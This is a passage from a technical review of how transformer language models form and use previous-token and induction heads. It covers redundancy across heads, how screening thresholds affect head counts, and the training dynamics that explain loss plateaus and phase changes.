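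Suppose k = 2 and the context has 100 candidate positions, of which one matches on both tokens, five match on one token, and 94 match on neither. At β = 2, the full match has a weight of 54.6, the partial matches 7.4 each, and the rest 1 each, so the full match gets only about 29 percent of the attention. At β = 5, it gets about 96 percent.

The softer setting is useful because full matches on several tokens are rare, and a head that used only full matches would often have one example or none. With a moderate β, the head relies on full matches when there are many and on partial matches otherwise. D'Angelo and colleagues show that this resembles the way older language models combined counts of short and long word sequences.

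They also trained models on chains with k = 2 and a vocabulary of five tokens. One was an ordinary two-layer transformer with layer normalization, an MLP block and learned biases for relative position. In its first layer, one head copied the token one back and another copied the token two back, both with sharply focused attention. In a version of the task where contexts ending in the same token tend to continue similarly, the simplified models trained alongside the transformer weighted the match on the most recent token more heavily than the match on the older one.

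These are clean copies, unlike L0H0's blurred average in the TransformerLens model. The task probably explains much of the difference. A chain with k = 2 always depends on two tokens, whereas useful repeats in ordinary text vary in length, and one blurred head can help with several lengths. Learned relative biases also give the head a separate parameter for each offset, so it can produce a sharp peak without rotating anything.

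The construction in *What One Cannot, Two Can* handles any k with only two first-layer heads, whose attention weights triple with each step back. This is less precise than using one head per offset. At k = 5, the head that covers offsets 1 to 5 gives 67 percent of its attention to the oldest token and 0.8 percent to the previous one, so a little noise could hide the previous token completely. Using one head per offset avoids this problem.

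### Recent-token attention across a whole layer

Several heads can shift by the same distance. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed at the company Goodfire, L1H1 gives the previous token around 60 percent of its attention, and many other heads, some of them in the same layer, also give it a substantial share.

The decomposition works on a layer's complete query matrix, which stacks all six heads. Each piece reads one direction of the residual stream and writes 128 numbers into the query of every head, so a single piece can affect all six. A piece counts as active on a token if removing it there would change the model's output, which the researchers trained a small network to estimate. By this measure the largest query piece and the largest key piece are active on nearly every token.

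They measured how the two pieces work together in each head. If a_h is the vector that the query piece writes into head h and b_h the vector that the key piece writes there, the strength at a given distance is

a_hᵀ R_τ b_h

where R_τ is the rotary matrix for that distance. The researchers corrected the signs for typical inputs and rescaled the values within each head, because every head has its own softmax and raw scores can't be compared between heads. The preference for nearby tokens found in L1H1 also appeared in other heads of the layer.

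Removing the query piece affected L1H1 and every other head that had paid much attention to recent tokens. Subtracting the contribution of this one pair of pieces from the attention scores had the same effect on individual prompts. This is good evidence that the heads depend on a shared, nearly constant query.

One piece that serves all six heads is weak evidence for a single mechanism, because the training procedure rewards decompositions in which few pieces are active at once. If six heads each learned to read the same nearly constant direction, the method would probably represent all six with one piece. The heads also keep separate softmaxes, and their attention patterns differ. L1H1, for example, peaks at offset 1 more than the others do.

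To compare what the heads copy, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how closely the OV circuits of each pair of heads match in the directions they read and the directions they write. They used a cosine, which is 1 if two heads use the same directions with the same strengths and 0 if their directions are at right angles. Directions in which the model's activations vary more count for more, so that weights no real input reaches do not distort the comparison. As a baseline, they computed the same cosine for random matrices.

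Compared with random subspaces, the subspaces the heads read from were about as similar to each other or slightly less so, and those they wrote to were about as similar or slightly more so. The researchers call these effects very weak, and conclude only that there is weak evidence that recent-token attention covers distinct subspaces in different heads. However, subspaces with chance-level similarity still overlap somewhat, because two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream have an average cosine of about 1/6 when all their gains are equal.

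A second head can add information if it reads different directions from the first. A 128-dimensional head discards 640 of the 768 directions of the token embedding, so a second head that reads some of those can distinguish tokens that the first gives the same code. For heads of dimension 64 that write random codes in separate subspaces, adding a second head lowers the typical overlap between two tokens from 0.125 to 0.088. By the Gaussian estimate, it also lowers the largest overlap among 50,000 tokens from roughly 0.58 to 0.41. If both heads read and write the same directions, the second only strengthens the record.

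### How many heads a screen finds

Larger models can have many previous-token heads. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, screened every head in three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses only some of them on each token. Xu ran the models on 2,000 sequences of 256 mostly random tokens, each ending in a token that had occurred once before. Xu measured each head's attention from the last position to the one before it and divided by a baseline to get a selectivity score. A head counted as part of the previous-token circuit if its score was at least 100 and was higher for this pattern than for the others in the screen, such as attention to BOS or to the current token.

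| Model | Heads in total | Previous-token heads, score at least 50 | Score at least 100 | Induction accuracy before removal | After removing the heads above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 13 | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 11 | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 12 | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% |

The counts depend a lot on the threshold, whose meaning is unclear. Xu's formula sets the baseline at an even spread over the other tokens, or 1/255 here, so a perfect previous-token head would score 255. But Xu reports scores of 10,477 for a head in OLMo and 98 million for one in Pythia 1B, so the actual baseline must have been different. It may have been the average attention the head gives to the other tokens, which Xu uses elsewhere in the paper. The table converts some scores into attention weights under both definitions.

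| Score | Attention to the previous token, baseline 1/255 | Attention to the previous token, baseline from the head's other attention |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 374 | impossible | 0.59 |
| 770 | impossible | 0.75 |
| 10,477 | impossible | 0.98 |

A head can pass the threshold of 100 under either definition while giving the previous token well under half its attention. The score also exaggerates differences between heads that already attend almost entirely to the previous token. Under the second definition, raising that attention from 0.98 to 0.998 multiplies the score by about ten but changes what the head writes by only 2 percent.

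The rule that classifies each head by its best-scoring pattern, by contrast, lowers the count of previous-token heads. A head that gives 0.5 of its attention to BOS, 0.4 to the previous token and 0.1 to everything else would score 170 on the previous token under the second definition, but 255 on BOS, so the screen would classify it as a BOS head. More than half the heads in Pythia 1B and over three quarters of those in OLMo 1B are classified as BOS heads, and some of them may well write a usable record of the previous token.

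The position from which Xu measured also matters. When Xu repeated the classification from five positions in a separate 124-million-parameter model, two of nine previous-token heads did not keep their label at all five. With a loose cutoff, nearly half the heads in GPT-2 small count as previous-token heads, so a count of eight or nine depends on the cutoff as well as the model.

In three smaller models, Xu found exactly one head with an extreme score, between about 24,000 and 82,000, and suggested that each model compresses the shift into one nearly perfect head. The larger models fit this pattern less neatly. Pythia 1B has two heads with scores above a million, and OLMoE has three between 2,000 and 5,200. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, report three sharp heads in one 114-million-parameter model, with average previous-token attention of 0.971, 0.953 and 0.948,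 in layers 3, 10 and 2. They used simple children's stories instead of random tokens, so part of the attention may depend on content.

Removing the eight or nine previous-token heads almost eliminated induction in all three of Xu's larger models. This supports the textbook account that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, but the experiment has weaknesses. An accuracy of 1 percent is only 20 correct answers out of 2,000. In OLMo and OLMoE, some of the previous-token heads are also induction heads, so the removal damaged induction directly. As a control, Xu removed random heads from the same layers, which left accuracies of 4.40, 2.20 and 1.30 percent. But the paper gives the same control figures for removing the three or four induction heads, so the control may not match the previous-token set in size. The result is clearest in Pythia 1B, where the two sets don't overlap, but even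 there it shows only that the group is necessary, not that each of the eight heads is.

### A unit or a behaviour?

The name "previous-token head" suggests that the shift belongs to a particular component, and there are good reasons to treat it that way. Each head has its own softmax, so its attention pattern is a property of that head, and researchers can remove or redirect one head and observe the effect. In the two-layer model, L0H3 picks out the previous token using position alone. In GPT-2 small, redirecting L4H11 with its output doubled changed which word the model copied.

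On the other reading, the name describes something that the heads in one or more layers do together. The three redundant heads that Singh and colleagues report fit this reading better, as does the query piece that supports recent-token attention in several heads. A researcher who studied only L1H1 in the Goodfire model would miss the previous-token information that neighbouring heads carry. L1H1 also does other things, such as attending to recent punctuation.

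If two heads in the same layer both put all their attention on the previous token, a single head with twice the dimension could write the sum of their outputs. Later layers would receive the same input either way, so in this case counting one head or two is just a choice of description.

For imperfect heads in the first layer, the corresponding quantity is a weighted sum. If head h gives the previous token a share a_h of its attention, the layer's total record of that token is

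(Σ_h a_h W_OV(h)) e_t(i−1)

Every head contributes to the shift, even one that fails a screen based on attention alone. Such screens don't account for the strength of the OV circuit. A head that puts 0.28 of its attention on the previous token and has an OV circuit three times as strong adds as long a vector as a head that puts 0.84 there. For first-layer heads, the sum of these contributions is easy to compute from the weights and the average attention.

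Heads that attend at different offsets can't be merged in this way. L0H0 sends the previous token and the one before it through the same W_OV, so later layers receive a blend of the two. L0H3 writes almost only the previous token, in its own encoding. Merging these heads would give both tokens the same encoding, and the induction head could no longer match [A] two back separately from [X] one back.

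## When does the head form during training, and what drives it?

A previous-token head contributes little to an induction circuit until a second-layer head reads its record, and the second-layer head has nothing to match until that record exists, so it is not obvious how training could produce either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the model's prediction error, or loss. If the previous-token head is useful only as part of the circuit, changing its weights slightly has close to zero effect on the loss while the second-layer head is missing, so gradient descent barely changes them.

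### Why the loss stays flat and then drops

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model in which three vectors must jointly match a target. With single numbers instead of vectors, the loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate (1 − abc)bc, and b and c at the corresponding rates. Each rate contains the other two numbers as factors, so if all three start near zero, they all change slowly at first. The table gives the time until abc reaches one half, in units set by the learning rate. Numbers that don't have to be learned are fixed at 1.

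| Numbers to learn | Time, starting from 0.1 | Time, starting from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Two | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Three | 9.1 | 99 |

The loss falls smoothly from the first step when there is one parameter to learn, but with two or three it plateaus and then drops quickly, which researchers call a phase change. The point where all the parameters are zero is a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls further out in some directions.

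### Clamping one step at a time

In the picture–label task of Singh and colleagues, only the last label counts toward the loss. Their models first stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, splitting their probability between the two labels in the sequence. Accuracy then rose to 99.99 percent as the induction heads formed. The researchers divide the circuit's work into five steps:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
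2. The head copies that token's information into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right subspaces (routing).
4. The second-layer head matches its query with the right key.
5. The second-layer head copies the attended label to the output.

To find out which steps delay the others, they clamped some steps, setting the corresponding activations to ideal values from the start of training and letting gradient descent learn the rest. They studied a single induction head in the second layer.

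| Clamped steps | Still to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | Plateau, then a phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attending back (1) | Steps 2 to 5 | Similar to the unclamped run |
| Whole first layer (1 and 2) | Steps 3 to 5 | Phase change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Value routing and copying out (part of 3, and 5) | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
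| First layer, value routing and copying out | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Value routing and copying out | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues conclude from these curves that three subcircuits interact. The first attends back and copies the token, the second matches queries with keys, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two.

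Giving the model a perfect previous-token attention pattern barely affected the phase change, so learning where to attend is not the main obstacle in this task. Clamping the whole first layer sped up learning much more, but it gave the model more than a finished previous-token head would. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, where letters stand for pictures and digits for labels, the researchers passed the second layer the shifted sequence A A 0 B A, saved its attention pattern, and applied that pattern to the original sequence. The second layer therefore never had to separate the record of the preceding token from the current token in a shared residual stream, which may explain some of the speed-up.

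The choice of code also affects how quickly the second layer learns. Singh and colleagues fixed the first layer at weights from fully trained models and retrained the second. The second layer learned much faster when the first-layer weights came from the same random initialization as its own than when they came from two other initializations. All three first layers should attend one position back and copy correctly, so the difference probably depends on whether the second layer's starting weights happen to read the directions that the first layer writes to.

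Clamping every first-layer head to previous-token attention severely slowed learning. The five first-layer heads that are not previous-token heads help the second layer copy labels. With the second layer's attention patterns held fixed, accuracy fell to 34 percent when those five heads were switched off, but was 99.85 percent when the three previous-token heads were switched off instead.

Adding more classes of pictures made matching slower to learn, and adding more labels made copying slower to learn. Both changes delayed the phase change, so its timing is weak evidence of when a previous-token head forms.

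### The second layer can learn first

Bietti and colleagues measured the order in which the parts of the induction circuit form, using their task with trigger characters. They counted only predictions of what follows a trigger from its second occurrence on. The first layer wrote a fixed random code for each token, and they removed the feed-forward layer. This left three matrices to train: each layer's attention matrix and the second layer's output matrix.

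For each matrix W, they listed the pairs of vectors (u_i, v_j) that it should associate in an ideal circuit, and computed

recall = share of pairs for which v_jᵀ W u_i is larger for the correct j than for any other

In the first layer, recall measures how often the query that best matches a position's key comes from the next position. Recall can be 1 while attention is still spread over several positions, because it depends only on the ranking.

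The researchers then froze some matrices until iteration 300 and watched how the others trained. The attention matrices learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix had been trained. The output matrix could learn the right associations alone, while attention was still almost uniform. The second layer's attention matrix was easier to learn with the first layer's frozen than the first layer's was with the second's frozen, though training both together worked better still.

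The output matrix can be learned first because the answer always appears somewhere in the context, while any other token is no more common there than usual. So even an average over the whole context contains a weak signal of the answer.

The second layer's attention matrix can learn next because a first-layer head with uniform attention already writes a faint record of earlier tokens at each position. Suppose the sequence has 256 tokens and the trigger first occurs at position 127, counting from 1. At position 128, which holds the answer, the trigger's code has a weight of 1/128, or 0.78 percent, while its average weight over all positions is only 0.28 percent. A second-layer head whose query matches the trigger's code will slightly favour position 128, even though no previous-token head exists yet.

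The first layer comes last. In a simplified version with a single trigger, Bietti and colleagues calculated what one gradient step from zero does to its attention matrix. Leaving out constants and small terms, the score between a query at position t and a key at position s becomes

score(t, s) ∝ (αα′/t) · P(first trigger at t − 1) · ([s = t − 1] − 1/t)

The bracket [s = t − 1] is 1 if s is the previous position and 0 otherwise, so only the previous position gets a positive score. The factors α and α′ measure how well the second layer's output and attention matrices have learned their associations. As in the toy model, the factors are multiplied, so the first layer gets no signal if either is zero.

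Because of the factor 1/t, early positions should learn faster, and in the experiments the first 64 positions learned much faster than the rest. Bietti and colleagues point out that the head only has to attend correctly after the first occurrence of each trigger, which is usually early. Their position vectors are random and frozen, so the matrix has to store each pair of neighbouring positions separately instead of learning one rotation for the whole context.

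The proof takes one gradient step on each matrix in the order just described, with unlimited data and a linear approximation of the second layer's softmax. It shows that this order can work, but assumes the order instead of deriving it. The experiments with frozen matrices are better evidence that training follows this order.

### Why the head settles on offset 1

The statistics of the data also favour particular offsets. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) studied sequences with a hidden causal graph, which specifies which earlier tokens each token depends on. They prove that gradient descent on a simplified two-layer transformer stores this graph in the first attention layer. The gradient of the attention matrix reflects the mutual information between tokens, which measures how much knowing one token reduces uncertainty about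 another.

In a Markov chain, each token depends directly only on the one before it. Suppose the chain has two equally common states and stays in its current state with probability 0.9. Neighbouring tokens then share 0.53 bits of information, tokens two apart share 0.32, and tokens three apart share 0.20. This decline is an example of the data processing inequality: information cannot increase as it passes through intermediate steps. The largest entries of the gradient are therefore at offset 1, and the model learns an induction circuit. With other dependencies, the first layer learns other offsets, and the researchers' trained transformers recovered a wide variety of graphs.

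Gibson and colleagues studied the start of this process in their reduced attention-only model, where two numbers govern the change from predicting by overall state frequencies to induction. The first, δ, is the first layer's preference for the previous state, and the second, β, is the strength of the second layer's match between the current state and the record. Both are close to zero on the plateau, where a rough calculation gives only a term in βδ. With only that term, gradient descent could just as easily make both numbers negative, which would not produce an induction head.

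A more careful calculation finds small slopes toward positive values of both, and early in training they grow at the rates

dδ/dt ≈ F/(3N) and dβ/dt ≈ I·H_N/(3N)

N is the sequence length, and H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, about 7.5 for N = 1,024. I is positive for every chain and comes mainly from the same weak record that a uniform first layer writes in Bietti and colleagues' model.

F comes mostly from the head's direct effect on the prediction. In a random chain with 10 states, some states tend to repeat, so the chain is slightly more likely than chance to be in the same state two steps later. The average probability is 0.108, compared with 0.1 if successive states were independent, and the excess summed over the 10 states gives F ≈ 0.08. Copying the previous state straight to the output therefore predicts the next one slightly better than chance. This starts the first layer attending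 one step back, although the finished circuit doesn't use this direct path.

The researchers tested the explanation by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random draw, which removed the direct benefit. The match strength β still grew in proportion to the training time t, but δ grew as t² instead of t. The theory predicts this if δ can grow only after β has started to grow, because the growth rate of δ is then proportional to β. The head still formed, so the direct benefit speeds up its formation but isn't necessary for it.

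Once both numbers are large enough, the softmax sharpens and the loss drops abruptly. Because β grows faster, the theory predicts a formation time proportional to N/log N when the model predicts only the state after the end of the sequence. Doubling the sequence length N from 1,024 to 2,048 should therefore make formation take about 1.8 times as long. The researchers confirmed this scaling in the reduced model and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP block. They caution that the theory doesn't cover some effects of more sophisticated optimizers and position schemes.

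Induction also competes with memorization. When Gibson and colleagues trained models on fewer than about 94 chains, the models memorized the chains instead of learning induction. Slowing only the learning of previous-state attention roughly doubled this threshold, because the slower first layer gave memorization more time to develop before induction.

### Proofs in which everything trains at once

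Most theoretical work on these circuits trains one component at a time and freezes the rest. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) train the attention matrices and the final output matrix of an attention-only transformer together. They define a set of simple operations, such as attending one position back or matching a token with its record, and prove that weights that start as a combination of these operations remain one under gradient descent. The proof covers a broad family of tasks, including ordinary induction.

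For a two-layer model with one head per layer, the set contains 28 operations, but only four grew noticeably. Three (attending back, matching and reading out the answer) make up the induction circuit. The fourth predicts the next token from the current one using a memorized list of pairs. When the researchers let the model change only along these four, training looked much the same as without the restriction.

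The memorized pairs came first, well before the other three had moved much. Once the model has them, the gradient that reaches the induction circuit shrinks by the factor

f_r + (1 − f_r) f_v

Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, which the model cannot memorize, and f_v is the share of the remaining questions where the context contradicts the memorized pair. If both are 0.1, the factor is 0.19, so the previous-token head's gradient is about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. But if the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the gradient is about b times as large.

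The proofs leave out part of what a first layer has to learn. Musat and colleagues assume orthogonal embeddings, interchangeable tokens and unlimited data. They also fix each head's output as a projection into its own subspace, so the model starts with a clean encoding of the previous token. They only sketch an extension to trained value matrices. The proof doesn't cover weights that start outside the set, although in the experiments such weights moved toward it.

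In a three-layer model with one head per layer, the previous-token head doesn't have to be in the first layer, because any of three pairs of layers can form the circuit. Musat and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which pair does.

### Timing in language models

On ordinary text, the direct effect on next-token prediction can be enough to form a previous-token head. The one-layer model of Elhage and colleagues had a head that attended to the current or the previous token, with no later head to read its output.

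Even in the picture–label task, the first layer helps directly early in training. Singh and colleagues cut the direct path from the first-layer heads to the output in checkpoints from different points in training. This raised the loss before the phase change but made almost no difference by the end of training. They cut the path for all eight heads at once, so the test doesn't show how much of the early benefit came from the previous-token heads.

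In larger models, the point at which induction heads appear limits how late previous-token heads can form. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examines eight checkpoints in each of seven Pythia models, a family of open language models. In all seven, induction heads emerge at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and their scores rise sharply before levelling off. If these heads rely on previous-token heads, the models must have had usable ones by then, less than 1 percent of the way through training. The checkpoints are too far apart to show which type of head formed first if both formed in quick succession.

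*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) gives a more continuous picture of training in the two-layer attention-only models that Hoogland and colleagues had studied earlier. The local learning coefficient measures a model's complexity, and the refined version measures that of a single component, such as one head. The curves for all the heads are similar at first, then diverge into distinctive shapes for different types of heads as the heads specialize. A leading hypothesis is that structure in the data causes this specialization. But the curves track complexity, and a head can become more complex without attending to the previous token. Determining whether previous-token heads form before induction heads also requires attention scores from the same checkpoints.

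### Why the orders differ

The synthetic experiments don't agree on a single order, and much of the difference comes from what each one fixed and what it rewarded.

| Model | Fixed from the start | What counted toward the loss | What grew first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bietti and colleagues | Embeddings and the first layer's code | What follows a repeated trigger | Output matrix, then matching, then attending back |
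| Gibson and colleagues, reduced model | A separate subspace for the record | The state after the end of the sequence | Matching and attending back together, with matching faster |
| Musat and colleagues, two layers | What each head writes | The last token of the final pair | Memorized pairs, then the three induction operations |

In the model of Bietti and colleagues, the first layer can do almost nothing useful on its own. Its output matrix is random and frozen, so the unembedding can't turn the layer's record of the preceding token into a prediction. The token after a trigger is also chosen at random in each sequence, so the token before the trigger doesn't help predict it. Every useful training signal has to reach the first layer through the second, so attending one position back is the last thing the model learns.

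In the reduced model of Gibson and colleagues, the head can directly help reduce the loss, and it starts to form immediately. Removing that benefit brings the order of learning closer to Bietti's, because the head then can't learn to attend back until matching develops. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* uses a loss that counts only the final item, as the picture–label task does, so any direct training pressure to attend one position back is probably weak in both.

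Language models predict every token, and the previous token is usually far more informative about the next one than it is in a random 10-state chain. The direct push should therefore be much stronger, and a previous-token head could form well before any induction head. The second layer would then have a clear record to match, leaving one part fewer to learn. Learning to match it may still take a while, because Singh and colleagues' model went through a phase change even with a perfect first layer from the start.
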